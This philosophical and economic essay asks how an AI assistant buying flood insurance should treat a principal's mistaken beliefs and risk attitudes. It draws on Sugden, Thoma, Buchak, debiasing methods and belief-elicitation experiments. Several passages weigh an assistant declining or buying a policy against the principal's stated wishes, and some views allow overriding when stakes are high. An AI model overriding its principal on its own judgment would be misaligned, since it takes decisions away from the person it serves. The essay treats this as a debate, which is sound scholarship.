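The economist Robert Sugden avoids the question of what a better-informed person would choose. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), which Thoma discusses, he addresses his recommendations to individual citizens, each of whom must be able to see that a policy is in their own interests. By his Opportunity Criterion, a person's welfare increases whenever they keep every option they had and gain at least one more. An insurer that adds a cheaper policy with a deductible makes its customers better off by this standard, whichever policy they buy.

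Applying the criterion doesn't require knowing a customer's beliefs or the true chance of a flood, which is an advantage when choices alone can't separate beliefs from values. Sugden is also sceptical that a perfectly rational and well-informed version of a person, whom he calls "SuperReasoner", would have consistent preferences for an economist to discover.

However, this criterion leaves many questions open. If the insurer replaces the $4,000 policy with the cheaper one, neither set of options contains the other, and Thoma notes that Sugden offers no way to rank such sets. A pharmacy that stocks another useless drug would also make Ron better off by this standard, even if he bought it and stayed ill. Telling a homeowner the true odds isn't an improvement under the criterion as stated, because it adds no policy to the list. An assistant that has to pick one policy needs a further rule, such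 as buying what the principal asks for.

Thoma thinks Sugden gives up too much. She defends a method due to Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which the economist discards choices that are clearly mistaken and defers to the rest. The method ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If somebody picks whichever of chocolate and bananas is at the front of the cafeteria line, the method leaves the two unranked. In the flood case, an economist using it could discard the principal's offer of $5,000 if there were clear evidence that a false belief led to it. They would then look for choices the principal had made without that mistake, whereas belief correction would calculate a new choice from the principal's utilities.

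### The unsafe bridge

Mill's most famous example in this debate is a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, he speaks only Japanese, so nobody nearby can warn him. Soft paternalists would allow someone to hold him back by force, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, they think he must be allowed to. Hard paternalists think he may sometimes be stopped even then.

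Warning the man, restraining him for a while and overriding him are thus separate steps. An assistant can warn its principal that the best evidence supports 5%. It can hold off buying until the principal can reply, which is like holding the man's arm. Declining the policy after the principal has heard the evidence and still wants it is like blocking the bridge. The delay is harmless only if the offer stays open. If the quote expires at midnight while the principal is asleep, waiting for an answer amounts to declining.

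Joel Feinberg's version of soft paternalism makes this a general rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it. When someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning, but must respect any voluntary choice the person then makes. Thoma notes that means paternalism can also justify interfering with a voluntary choice, if it comes from bad judgement about means. The two views therefore give the same advice about a homeowner who has never seen the flood map, at least if there is time to show it to them, but disagree about one who has studied it and still believes the risk is 10%.

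### When deference defeats the person's own aim

The best argument against deference is that it can give people the opposite of what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a man who tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. He doesn't want to be hurt, so a bystander who defers to his judgement and lets him jump serves none of his goals. Conly makes a much broader claim in *Against Autonomy*. She argues that people are so often irrational that their autonomous choices undercut their own goals, and that in many cases governments would serve those goals better by preventing those choices.

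With flood insurance, the harm from deferring depends on whether the person overestimates or underestimates the danger. For the principal with logarithmic utility, who overestimates it, the $4,000 policy costs roughly $600 more than it would be worth to them at the correct odds. Underestimating the danger can be far worse. The principal with ρ = 4 who thinks the chance of a flood is 2.4% would refuse a policy at $6,000, although they would pay about $9,500 if they knew the odds. An assistant that defers to them leaves them exposed to losing half their wealth.

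The usual answer is to tell people the odds and then let them choose. Cholbi, following Shiffrin, explains why this generally isn't paternalistic. Giving someone reasons in the sincere hope of persuading them shows at least some confidence in their ability to respond to reasons, and leaves the decision with them. Telling people the odds would also deal with most of the cases that make deference look foolish, such as Norma's, since she only needs someone to tell her which box has the apple.

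Informing people can become a way of steering them, however. Cholbi cites George Tsai's argument that someone can offer good reasons and still fail to respect the listener, for instance by overwhelming them with information while pressing for a quick decision. Wording can also steer people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. An assistant that knew this could steer a patient's choice without saying anything false. It would be better to give both figures and leave time for questions.

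A principal can also let someone else judge the odds. Many people hire a financial adviser because they don't trust their own estimates, and according to Cholbi, consent removes the charge of paternalism as long as the consent is minimally rational. An assistant instructed to use the best available probabilities can decline the $4,000 policy without overriding anyone. On this view, though, the assistant can't assume it has that instruction merely because a sensible principal would have given it.

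Informing people won't always work, because some won't believe the evidence. If the principal with logarithmic utility still believes 7.4% after a fair explanation, a defender of deference will tell the assistant to buy the policy and accept that the principal is probably wasting $600. The principal who still believes 2.4% is a harder case, because the mistake could cost them $50,000. Cholbi treats paternalism as a powerful objection but not an absolute one, so his account could allow the assistant to insure that principal anyway if the benefit is large enough. Someone who thinks a competent adult's decision is final would have to leave them uninsured.

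## The case that risk attitudes cannot be cleanly separated from beliefs and ends

The rival policies of belief correction and deference both treat the principal's estimate of the odds as separate from their values. Some economists and philosophers doubt that an assistant can separate the two. They mainly criticize a method for removing "biases" from risky choices, which Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed for health care in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*. The method resembles belief correction because it keeps a person's utilities and replaces the weights they gave to the outcomes.

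### Removing biases from a choice

The method starts from a problem in measuring how good people think a state of health is, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). An interviewer can ask what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living in a given state for sure. Under expected utility, that chance equals the utility of the state. The interviewer can instead fix the chance and ask which state of health would be as good as the gamble. The two sets of answers should agree, but often they don't. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, writes that people seem more averse to risk when they have to name a probability than when they have to name a state of health.

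Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker explain the conflict with prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. It adds two things to expected utility. One is loss aversion: results below some reference point, usually what the person has now, count for more than equal gains above it. The other is probability weighting, which means that people respond to a probability as if it were higher or lower than it is. In their version, an outcome x below the reference point r has the adjusted utility

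u*(x) = u(r) − λ[u(r) − u(x)]

where λ measures loss aversion and is at least 1. Outcomes at or above r keep their ordinary utility.

In an example from Sugden, you win a competition and can take either €100 or a 50–50 gamble on nothing or €250. You might see both prizes as gains, or you might see the €100 as already yours, so that the gamble risks losing €100 for a chance of gaining another €150. Suppose you value every euro equally, weigh losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and don't distort probabilities. If you see both prizes as gains, the gamble is worth €125 to you and you take it. If you see the €100 as yours, ending up with nothing counts as 100 − 2 × 100 = −100. The gamble is then worth the average of −100 and 250, which is €75, so you keep the €100.

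To correct for this, the analyst estimates a person's utilities, loss aversion (λ) and probability weights by fitting prospect theory to their choices. The analyst then sets λ to 1, replaces each weight with the actual probability, and calculates expected utility with the estimated utilities. In the example, the gamble comes out at €125 however you think of it, so the analyst recommends it.

Bleichrodt and colleagues report an experiment in which the correction removed the discrepancies between the two health questions. They recommend it only where nobody can talk through the inconsistencies with the person. In a passage that Sugden quotes, they blame the inconsistencies on "deficiencies in our measurement instruments", and they don't accuse anyone of irrationality. Other economists have since used similar methods to argue that people make mistakes in their private lives and need help to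 avoid them.

### What the recovered utilities may leave out

Thoma argues that this kind of debiasing isn't the mild, means-only paternalism it appears to be. She assumes for the sake of argument that expected utility is the right standard for rational choice and that prospect theory describes people accurately, but she still doubts that the recovered utilities measure everything a person wants.

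A utility function over outcomes leaves out anything people value about the gamble itself. Some people enjoy the thrill of a bet, hate the anxiety of waiting, or care a great deal about having no chance of a loss. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, argue that risk attitudes in general are "desires about how chances are distributed", so they assign utilities to chances of outcomes as well as to the outcomes themselves. If they are right, a wish to be sure of keeping one's house can be an end, and an assistant that discards it is overriding that end. A person whose wishes about chances conflict with their wishes about outcomes may still be irrational. But Thoma points out that the conflict is then among their ends, and someone who claims to correct only means should not settle it.

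The usual answer is to describe outcomes more fully. Ending up with nothing after turning down a sure €100 can count as a different outcome from ending up with nothing when no sure money was on offer, and so can have a lower utility. This works in theory, but the assistant has to know which description fits the person. Thoma imagines two people who make the same choices, although one cares only about money and the other also cares about the probability of avoiding any loss. An analyst would give them the same utility function, which would capture everything the first person cares about but leave out the second person's concern with that probability.

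Loss aversion raises the same difficulty. Someone with a high loss-aversion coefficient (λ) may mind losses more than they value gains, or the wording of the question may have swayed them. Bleichrodt and colleagues want to remove only the effect of wording, and would count a real reason for minding losses as part of the person's utility. Thoma doubts that analysts can tell the effect of wording from a real reason in practice, at least from choices alone.

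A further problem, even for people who care only about outcomes, is that the shape of a utility function doesn't distinguish a dislike of gambling from having little use for more of a good. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves and refuses to swap it for an even chance of no copies or three. When an analyst concludes that he is risk-averse, the gambler replies that this is nonsense, because he has no use for a second or third copy. Someone else might want all three copies but refuse because they dislike gambling. Expected-utility theory represents both refusals with a utility function that flattens out.

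The utilities recovered with prospect theory could contain the same mixture, unless loss aversion and probability weighting account for all of the person's pure risk attitude. Thoma cites a 2007 study by Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker which suggests that they do. In that study, these utilities matched people's direct judgements of how strongly they preferred one outcome to another, with no risk involved. But the study covered only gambles with two money prizes, both gains, which are quite different from insuring a house.

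### The Cookie Monster's choice

Thoma's other objection is that even a perfect measure of a person's ends wouldn't settle how much risk the person should take in pursuing them. Her example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, however many he has already had. Offered 47 cookies for certain or a 50–50 gamble on 0 or 100, he takes the 47, even though the gamble yields 50 on average. He would take any sure number above 45. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, also values every cookie equally, but she takes the gamble unless the sure number is at least 50.

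The cousins want the same thing and face the same odds. Thoma thinks neither is irrational, though she allows that more extreme attitudes might be. Both can satisfy all the axioms of expected-utility theory. If no cookies has a utility of 0 and 100 cookies has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so the Cookie Monster must assign that utility to 45 cookies and his cousin to 50. The Cookie Monster likes the hundredth cookie as much as the first, so his utility function curves only because he is reluctant to risk ending up with none.

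Suppose an analyst tries to debias him. The analyst gives him a linear utility function, which correctly measures how much he values cookies, and attributes his caution to probability weighting. Because he treats the gamble as worth 45 cookies, the analyst infers that he treats a 50% chance of 100 cookies as if it were a 45% chance. The analyst changes the 45% back to 50%, calculates that the gamble is worth 50 cookies, and chooses it for him, which leaves him with nothing half the time. The analyst has respected how much he values cookies but has made him pursue them the way his cousin does, which is no more rational than his own way.

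A defender of debiasing could say that the Cookie Monster is the wrong example, because he already obeys expected-utility theory and the method is for people who don't. Thoma accepts that those people are making some mistake. But debiasing treats the whole effect of loss aversion and probability weighting as a mistake, as though everyone were trying and failing to be risk-neutral. Measured risk attitudes vary widely between people, and she thinks it very unlikely that they would all disappear if people made their own choices consistent.

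She would prefer to ask people how they want to resolve their inconsistencies, which might remove the need for paternalism. Where that isn't possible, she suggests using the expected-utility model that best fits the person's actual choices, which changes those choices as little as consistency allows. For the Cookie Monster, this is the model with the bent utility function, in which 45 cookies have a utility of 0.5. Under that model, the sure 47 cookies are better than the gamble, so he keeps them. For a person who values every dollar equally but is very cautious with money, debiasing would remove the caution, whereas the best-fitting model would keep most of it as a curved utility function.

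### Risk attitude as a third ingredient

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, goes further and argues that expected-utility theory is too strict about what counts as rational. Take a gamble whose worse outcome is x₁ and whose better outcome, x₂, has probability p. Its expected utility is

EU = u(x₁) + p[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

In words, the person gets at least the worse outcome, and the chance of improving on it adds the size of the improvement times its probability. Buchak replaces that probability with a function of it, r(p), to give what she calls risk-weighted expected utility:

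REU = u(x₁) + r(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

The risk function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the two formulas are the same. If r(p) = p², a person who values every dollar equally thinks a coin flip for $0 or $100 is worth $0 + 0.25 × $100 = $25. Bob, who would pay at most 10 cents for a fair coin bet on a dollar, has r(0.5) = 0.1.

The same risk function gives another explanation of the flood insurance example. Suppose a principal values every dollar equally, correctly believes that the chance of a flood is 5%, and has r(p) = p². Going without insurance is worth 50,000 + 0.95² × 50,000 = $95,125 to them, so they would pay up to $4,875 for full cover, almost as much as the risk-neutral principal who believed the chance was 10%. Debiasing would cut the figure to $2,500 for both, although only the risk-neutral principal is wrong about the chance of a flood.

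Buchak's theory can also account for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais identified in 1953. Most people would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. But most would also rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No set of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. With r(p) = p², both make sense for somebody who values $5 million twice as much as $1 million. Cutting the chance of getting nothing from 1% to zero matters more to them than cutting it from 50% to 49%.

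Buchak says that a risk function is neither a belief nor a desire. Bob isn't pessimistic about the coin, and he doesn't have to want less risk for its own sake. His risk function describes how he goes about getting what he wants, specifically how much he prioritizes a decent minimum over a chance at something much better. Stefánsson and Bradley think this makes risk attitudes too different from desires, and that their own account better captures what being cautious is like. The caution belongs to the principal on either view, so an assistant doesn't have to settle that dispute. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, rejects theories like Buchak's and defends the orthodox one. But Thoma's objection still applies even if Pettigrew is right, because the Cookie Monster obeys the orthodox axioms.

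Buchak's work gives less support to the broader claim that beliefs and risk attitudes are impossible to separate. Her theorem shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, they determine a single probability function and a single risk function. Neth turns this theorem into a procedure for measuring the two functions separately. The procedure works only if the person follows Buchak's theory and the observer sees far more choices than one offer for an insurance policy.

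### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Thoma and Buchak assume that people have reasonably definite attitudes that an analyst can get right or wrong. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that economists who try to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they made no errors implicitly picture an inner rational agent trapped inside an outer psychological shell. On that picture, removing the shell's errors would reveal a complete and consistent set of preferences.

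Sugden develops the criticism with the two health questions. Expected-utility theory can show that a person's answers are inconsistent, but many sets of preferences would be consistent, and nothing in the theory identifies one of them as the person's own. He imagines asking someone to reconsider their answers. The person replies that they have no firm preference between the two options, that their inclination depends on which description they have in mind, and that they see no reason to change either answer. Sugden compares this to the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces, where it would be a mistake to ask which is correct.

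How much of a person's caution remains after debiasing also depends on which version of prospect theory the analyst picks. Sugden notes that the version Bleichrodt and colleagues use leaves some aversion to risk in the utility function. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, almost all caution about modest sums comes from effects that Bleichrodt and colleagues would probably class as biases. Debiasing could therefore leave the same person with much of their caution under one version and almost none under the other.

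He thinks planners can still use people's stated preferences. A public health service, for example, has to divide a limited budget between treatments and should be able to justify its decisions consistently. It can adjust stated preferences until they meet its own standard of consistency (he calls this regularisation), as long as it doesn't claim to have found what people really wanted all along. He thinks a financial adviser could do the same with a client's answers to a risk questionnaire. An AI assistant could too, if it told its principal that it had partly constructed the preferences it was using.

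*The econ within or the econ above* defends reconstructing people's preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how well they reason. That may answer the charge that such reconstruction rests on bad psychology, but it doesn't obviously help an assistant choose between sets of attitudes that fit together equally well.

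### Beliefs that people value holding

Sometimes a belief matters to a person apart from any choice it leads to. Hope of recovery can make months of treatment bearable, and a patient may value that hope much as others value the thrill of a bet. The expected-utility formula has no separate term for the value the patient places on holding a belief.

Suppose a patient thinks a treatment has a 30% chance of curing her, while the evidence supports 10%. A cure is worth 100 units to her, and the side effects would do 15 units of harm. By her own estimate, the treatment is worth 30 − 15 = 15 units. With the probability corrected, it is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so correcting her belief implies that she should refuse it. But suppose the hope she gets during treatment from believing she has a 30% chance is itself worth 8 units to her. The treatment is then worth 10 + 8 − 15 = 3 units at the true odds, and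 she should accept it.

She gets those 8 units only as long as she believes the wrong figure. If the assistant asks what she would choose if she were informed, it is asking about someone who has lost much of that hope and may well refuse the treatment. If it counts the hope but doesn't tell her the real odds, it is relying on her mistake to justify the treatment. Assigning utilities to chances, as Stefánsson and Bradley do, doesn't solve this problem, because their theory is about the real chances of an outcome and her hope depends on the chance she believes in.

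Learning the truth would relieve the homeowner who lies awake over an exaggerated flood risk, but it would be a loss for the patient. An assistant can hardly ask her how much she values a false belief without drawing her attention to it, though it could ask at the start how much she wants to know about her chances. The conflict also arises only when hope depends on getting the odds wrong, and many people can hope for a cure while knowing the chance is 10%.

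### How far a plain correction can go

Defenders of belief correction can reply that most of these objections are about people who already know the odds. Thoma sets false beliefs aside by assuming the policy-maker and the person have the same information, and Sugden accepts that a factual belief can be incorrect. A principal who misreads 1 in 20 on a flood map as 1 in 10 has made an error under any theory of rationality. The assistant can point to the figure on the map without estimating a utility or deciding which kinds of caution are reasonable.

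Thoma's own alternative depends on someone having checked the principal's beliefs. If a principal misread the map, and an assistant assumes they know the odds when it looks for the expected-utility model that best fits their offer, it will mistake the misreading for a preference for safety.

An assistant that has to choose without consulting the principal can sometimes still avoid the disputed steps. Correcting an overestimate of the danger can only lower what insurance is worth to someone, and anyone who isn't fond of risk will pay at least the expected loss of $2,500. So if a principal offered at most $5,000 because they overestimated the risk, a policy at $2,000 is worth buying and one at $6,000 is not, whether they follow expected utility or Buchak's theory. At $4,000, the choice depends on how cautious they are, so the objections apply again.

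Two models that fit the same choice may give similar advice if the new decision is much like the old one. Suppose a principal believes the chance of a flood is 10% and would pay up to $9,500 for cover. Buchak's theory fits this offer with r(p) = p² and a linear utility function, and expected utility fits it with a ρ of about 2.1. With the belief corrected to 5%, the highest acceptable price is $4,875 in the first model and about $5,000 in the second, so an assistant using either model would buy at $4,000. But suppose the same principal also has a 5% chance of losing a $500 phone. The first model implies that they would pay up to about $49 to insure it, and the second only about $25. At a price of $35, the first assistant would buy the insurance and the second would not, even though they agree about the odds and have learnt from the same choice.

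The reply also assumes that the assistant knows what the principal believes. Sugden notes that in many of the experiments behind prospect theory, researchers told people the exact probabilities, and people still chose as if the probabilities were different. So a principal who acts as if a flood had a 10% chance may know that the chance is 5%. Sugden also doubts that people always have a definite description of their options in mind when they choose. The principal who misread the map can say where the 10% came from, but someone who has felt uneasy about the river for years may never have thought of a number.

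## Measuring beliefs when risk attitudes distort the answers

The obvious way to find out what a principal believes about the odds is to ask. Economists mostly avoided this until the 1990s because they held that one should trust what people do, not what they say. Manski looked for the scientific basis of that principle and found little. In 1946 one economist had criticised interviews with businessmen, and around 1960 a few studies concluded that people's verbal assessments of their household finances predicted their purchases poorly. Economists then drew the much broader conclusion that all data on expectations were suspect.

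### Asking for a percentage

Manski argues that researchers who refuse to ask people about their beliefs have to guess them, and that a wrong guess can badly distort their conclusions about people's values. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much college would raise their earnings. A researcher who assumes they consider their ability may conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings at all.

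Beliefs are easier to compare when people report them as percentages. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asks workers how likely they are to lose their job in the next year and offers replies from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Two workers who both choose "fairly likely" may have different chances in mind. Asking for a percentage puts everyone's answers on the same scale, so researchers can check one answer against another and sometimes against what actually happens.

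People answer questions that ask for a percent chance as readily as verbal ones, and they use the whole scale, although sceptics told Manski that they would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100. In one national survey, 3,561 workers gave the percent chance that they would lose their job within a year. The average answer was 14.7% and the median was 5%, with at least a quarter saying zero and at least a quarter saying 20% or more. People usually round to the nearest 5%, except near 0 and 100. This is rather coarse for the flood example, since a homeowner who believes 7% could easily say 5% or 10%. Manski suggests letting people who have no precise figure in mind give a range.

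A more serious doubt is that people who earn nothing for an honest answer may not give one. Manski replies that nobody can refute this objection directly, because nobody can observe what respondents think. Researchers can still check whether the answers are sensible and consistent, and he reports that they mostly are when the event is well defined and matters to the person's life. He also knew of no evidence that lack of payment affects questions about expectations more than other survey questions. However, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) cites several later laboratory experiments in which paying people for accuracy produced better answers.

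### The quadratic scoring rule

A proper scoring rule is a payment for a stated probability under which a risk-neutral person does best by stating their true belief. The most popular is the quadratic rule. Let p be the probability that a person believes and r the one they report. They receive 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't, in dollars or any other unit. Their expected payment is

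p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and lowers the average payment otherwise. Someone who cares only about the average payment should therefore report their true belief, p.

The squares are essential because without them a person could expect to earn more by misreporting their belief. Suppose the payment were r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. Someone who believes the event has an 80% chance would expect 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r, which is greatest when r = 1, so they would do best to report 100%.

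The quadratic rule stops working when people dislike risk. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) used a version that paid up to $100. A report of 75% earned $93.75 if the event happened and $43.75 if it didn't, while a report of 50% earned $75 either way. A cautious person can therefore reduce their risk by reporting a probability closer to 50% than they believe.

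Take someone who believes 80% and whose utility is the square root of the payment. They choose r to maximise

0.8√[1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.2√(1 − r²)

An honest report of 0.8 would pay 0.96 if the event happens and only 0.36 if it doesn't. Since an extra cent matters more to them when they have less, they gain by lowering r a little. They should stop where the gain from lowering it further equals the cost:

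0.2r/√(1 − r²) = 0.8(1 − r)/√[1 − (1 − r)²]

This holds at r ≈ 0.737, so they report about 74%.

The distortion is proportionally larger for rare events. By the same calculation, a homeowner with square-root utility who correctly believes that the chance of a flood is 5% would report about 10.5%. An assistant that took this answer at face value would infer that the homeowner believed the risk was about twice its true level, and would try to correct an accurate belief.

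This calculation applies the square root to the payment alone. If people considered the payment as part of their total wealth, their utility would be almost a straight line over such small sums and they would report honestly. But Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, point to systematic evidence that people act as if they were risk-averse even over small laboratory payments.

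### Correcting the reports afterwards

An analyst who knows how a person distorts their reports can work backwards from a report to the belief behind it. Offerman, Sonnemans, van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) do this without deciding why the person distorts their reports. As Andersen and colleagues describe the method, each person first answers under the quadratic rule for events whose probabilities they know. Suppose somebody reports 74% for an event they know has an 80% chance. If they later report 74% for rain tomorrow, the analyst takes their belief to be 80%.

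This requires the same person to do both tasks with the same payments, and it assumes that they distort known and unknown probabilities in the same way. That assumption is strong, because many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with vague odds. This preference, which economists call ambiguity aversion, could make someone more cautious when betting on rain than on a numbered wheel.

Andersen and colleagues instead estimate risk attitudes and beliefs together. Their 140 subjects chose between lotteries with stated odds and prizes from $0 to $100, which gave evidence of how risk-averse they were. The subjects also reported probabilities for real events, about half under the quadratic rule and the rest under a linear one. The linear rule can also reveal a belief if the analyst knows how risk-averse the person is. The analyst then uses a statistical model to find the combination of risk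 aversion and beliefs that makes the subjects' answers most probable.

For example, a report of 67% means a belief of 67% if the person is risk-neutral, but about 72% if they have square-root utility. If the lottery choices leave the analyst unsure how risk-averse the person is, even an exact-looking report may be a rather imprecise measure of the belief, and the method quantifies this uncertainty. In the experiment, the beliefs Andersen and colleagues inferred after allowing for risk aversion were very different from those they inferred by assuming risk neutrality.

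The method can also use estimates of risk aversion from other people in the same population. This is convenient for a researcher who wants averages, but less useful for an assistant with one principal, because the assistant would be interpreting the principal's answer using other people's attitudes to risk.

The estimated beliefs also depend on which theory of choice the analyst assumes. *Eliciting Beliefs*, an earlier working paper from the same team (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2009), calls them "fragile" for this reason. Its subjects placed bets in mid-2006 with nine imaginary bookmakers who offered different odds on the same event, such as Brazil winning the World Cup or Donald Rumsfeld resigning by the end of the year. A risk-neutral person should back the event with every bookmaker whose odds imply a lower probability than their own, and bet against it with the rest, so the point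 at which they switch roughly reveals their belief. If the person isn't risk-neutral, the analyst needs to assume a model of how they choose to infer their belief from the switching point.

The belief inferred from a report of 74% under the quadratic rule can depend heavily on the model of the person's risk attitudes. A risk-neutral person who gives this report believes 74%, while one with square-root utility believes about 80%. Someone who follows Buchak's theory, values every dollar equally and squares the probability of the better outcome must believe about 86%, because a person like this with belief p reports p² whenever p² is above one half. Lottery choices can help to tell these people apart, but the report alone can't, just as the $5,000 offer for flood insurance couldn't.

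### Payment in chances of winning

Another approach changes the payment so that a person's attitude to risk no longer matters. Harrison and colleagues convert the quadratic rule's payment into points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $50. Someone who reports a 30% chance that a ball drawn from a cage will be red gets a 51% chance of the prize if it is red and a 91% chance if it is white.

There are now only two possible outcomes, $50 and nothing. Give them utilities of 1 and 0. The person's expected utility is then simply their overall chance of winning:

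p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²)

A risk-neutral person paid in money maximises this same formula, so the best report is again r = p. The shape of the utility function doesn't matter, because the only possible outcomes are $50 and nothing. Harrison and colleagues show that the result also covers people who weight probabilities, as in Buchak's theory, provided that a higher chance of winning always gets a higher weight. Such people still want the highest overall chance of winning, but the result requires them to combine the two stages, the ball and then the prize draw, into one chance.

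Hossain and Okui presented a version of this method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). The experimenter draws a random number and pays a fixed prize if the person's squared error is smaller than that number. In their experiments, this brought reports closer to the true probability. Harrison and colleagues also found that reports moved in the direction expected if the method had reduced the effect of risk aversion. The average report from people playing for chances of winning matched the belief that the researchers estimated for people playing for money, after adjusting for the latter group's risk attitudes.

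In a harsher test, Danz and colleagues showed students at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn and asked them to report the chance that the computer would select the red one, which was stated on the screen. Students could win $8 under the binarized rule, and the instructions said that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The versions of the test differed in how much information students received about the payments, and about 60 students took part in each. The table gives the percentage of answers that differed from the stated chance.

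| What students learnt about the payments | All questions | Stated chance of 50% | Other stated chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full numerical details | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Full details and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

With full details, 85% of the students misreported the chance at least once in ten rounds, and their errors tended towards 50%. The calculator, which combined the two stages into a single chance of winning, removed this tendency, but its effect on the overall error rate was not statistically significant. In another version, students learnt about the payments gradually from feedback, and their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

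Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, since the students' choices between lotteries didn't predict who would misreport. Danz and colleagues point to how little a wrong answer reduces the chance of winning. Under the (r − p)² formula, reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers that chance by only one percentage point, from 84% to 83%. On the screen, the student sees that the change raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue and lowers it from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. One student explained that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up, and mostly reported 50%. When the experimenters offered the same lotteries without mentioning beliefs, a large majority again failed to pick the one with the best overall chance.

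The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When they withheld the details of the payments, men were more overconfident than women, which helped to explain the difference in entry. The gap in confidence disappeared when they gave the details.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the lean towards 50%, but it reanalyses the original data and so isn't independent evidence. These results are compatible with those of Harrison and colleagues, who compared the answers of whole groups, because paying in chances can bring the average closer to the truth while many individuals still misreport. But an assistant needs its own principal's belief, and a lean towards 50% would overstate a low estimate of the chance of a flood. The lowest chance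 in the Pittsburgh experiment was 20%, so we can only guess how far people would distort a belief of 5%.

The practical advice would be to tell people that honesty pays best and give the payment details only to those who ask. Only one of the 60 students who got no details asked for them. The others can't have been responding to the exact incentives, because they didn't know them. They trusted the experimenters' statement that honesty paid best, which makes a carefully worded unpaid question seem less inferior to a paid one than the theory suggests.

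Researchers can also infer beliefs from choices instead of asking for a probability. In *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017) asked 82 students in Rotterdam to choose between two bets on the temperature there on a January afternoon. One paid €50 if it was below some level, and the other paid the same if it was above. The experimenters varied the level until the student had no preference. Because the prizes were the same, the student must then have thought the two events equally likely, whatever their utility function and however much they disliked vague odds. The level at which students had no preference averaged 2.6°C and hardly changed when the prize fell to €10.

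Two more questions of this kind, and an assumption about the general shape of people's beliefs, gave a full set of probabilities for each student. These were well calibrated and close to the results of a much longer procedure. Beliefs about rare events would be harder to measure this way. An assistant could ask its principal which river level this year's peak is as likely to exceed as not, then split the range above that level in the same way, and so on. Reaching an event with a probability of 1 in 16 would take four splits, and errors would build up. If the assistant fitted a curve after two or three questions instead, its estimate of how likely the principal thinks a flood is would depend heavily on the curve it had assumed.

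### When money is worth more in one event

Comparing bets on high and low water has another weakness. Like every payment method described so far, it assumes that €50 is worth as much to the principal in a flood as in a dry year. Without that assumption, bets alone don't reveal beliefs. This is the problem of state-dependent utility, which the example of the wife betting on her husband's recovery illustrated.

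To see why, suppose a person believes that event s has probability pₛ, and that receiving x in that event has utility uₛ(x). They judge an option by adding up pₛuₛ(x) over all the events. Now pick different probabilities qₛ, none of them zero, and rescale the utility in each event:

vₛ(x) = (pₛ/qₛ)uₛ(x)

Then qₛvₛ(x) = pₛuₛ(x) in every event. For example, where the new probability is twice the old one, the new utility is half the old one. Every option has the same expected utility as before, so both descriptions predict the same choices.

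The same rescaling relates the two principals who place identical bets on a flood. One correctly believes the chance of a flood is 5%, and values a dollar at about 2.11 units in a flood and 1 unit otherwise. Multiplying each probability by the value of a dollar gives 0.05 × 2.11 ≈ 0.106 and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The other is risk-neutral and believes the chance is 10%, which gives the same products if a dollar is worth about 1.056 units whether or not it floods.

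Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports that some theorists see no problem here, because they treat the probabilities as just a convenient part of a formula that predicts choices, and all the descriptions predict them equally well. Leonard Savage, whose theory underlies the usual way of inferring beliefs from bets, admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Any of the descriptions is good enough for an assistant that copies its principal's choices, but not for one that corrects the principal's beliefs, because the descriptions predict different choices once the assistant changes the probability. With the chance of a flood set to 5%, the principal who values dollars equally would pay $2,500 for full cover, while the one who needs money more in a flood would still pay $5,000.

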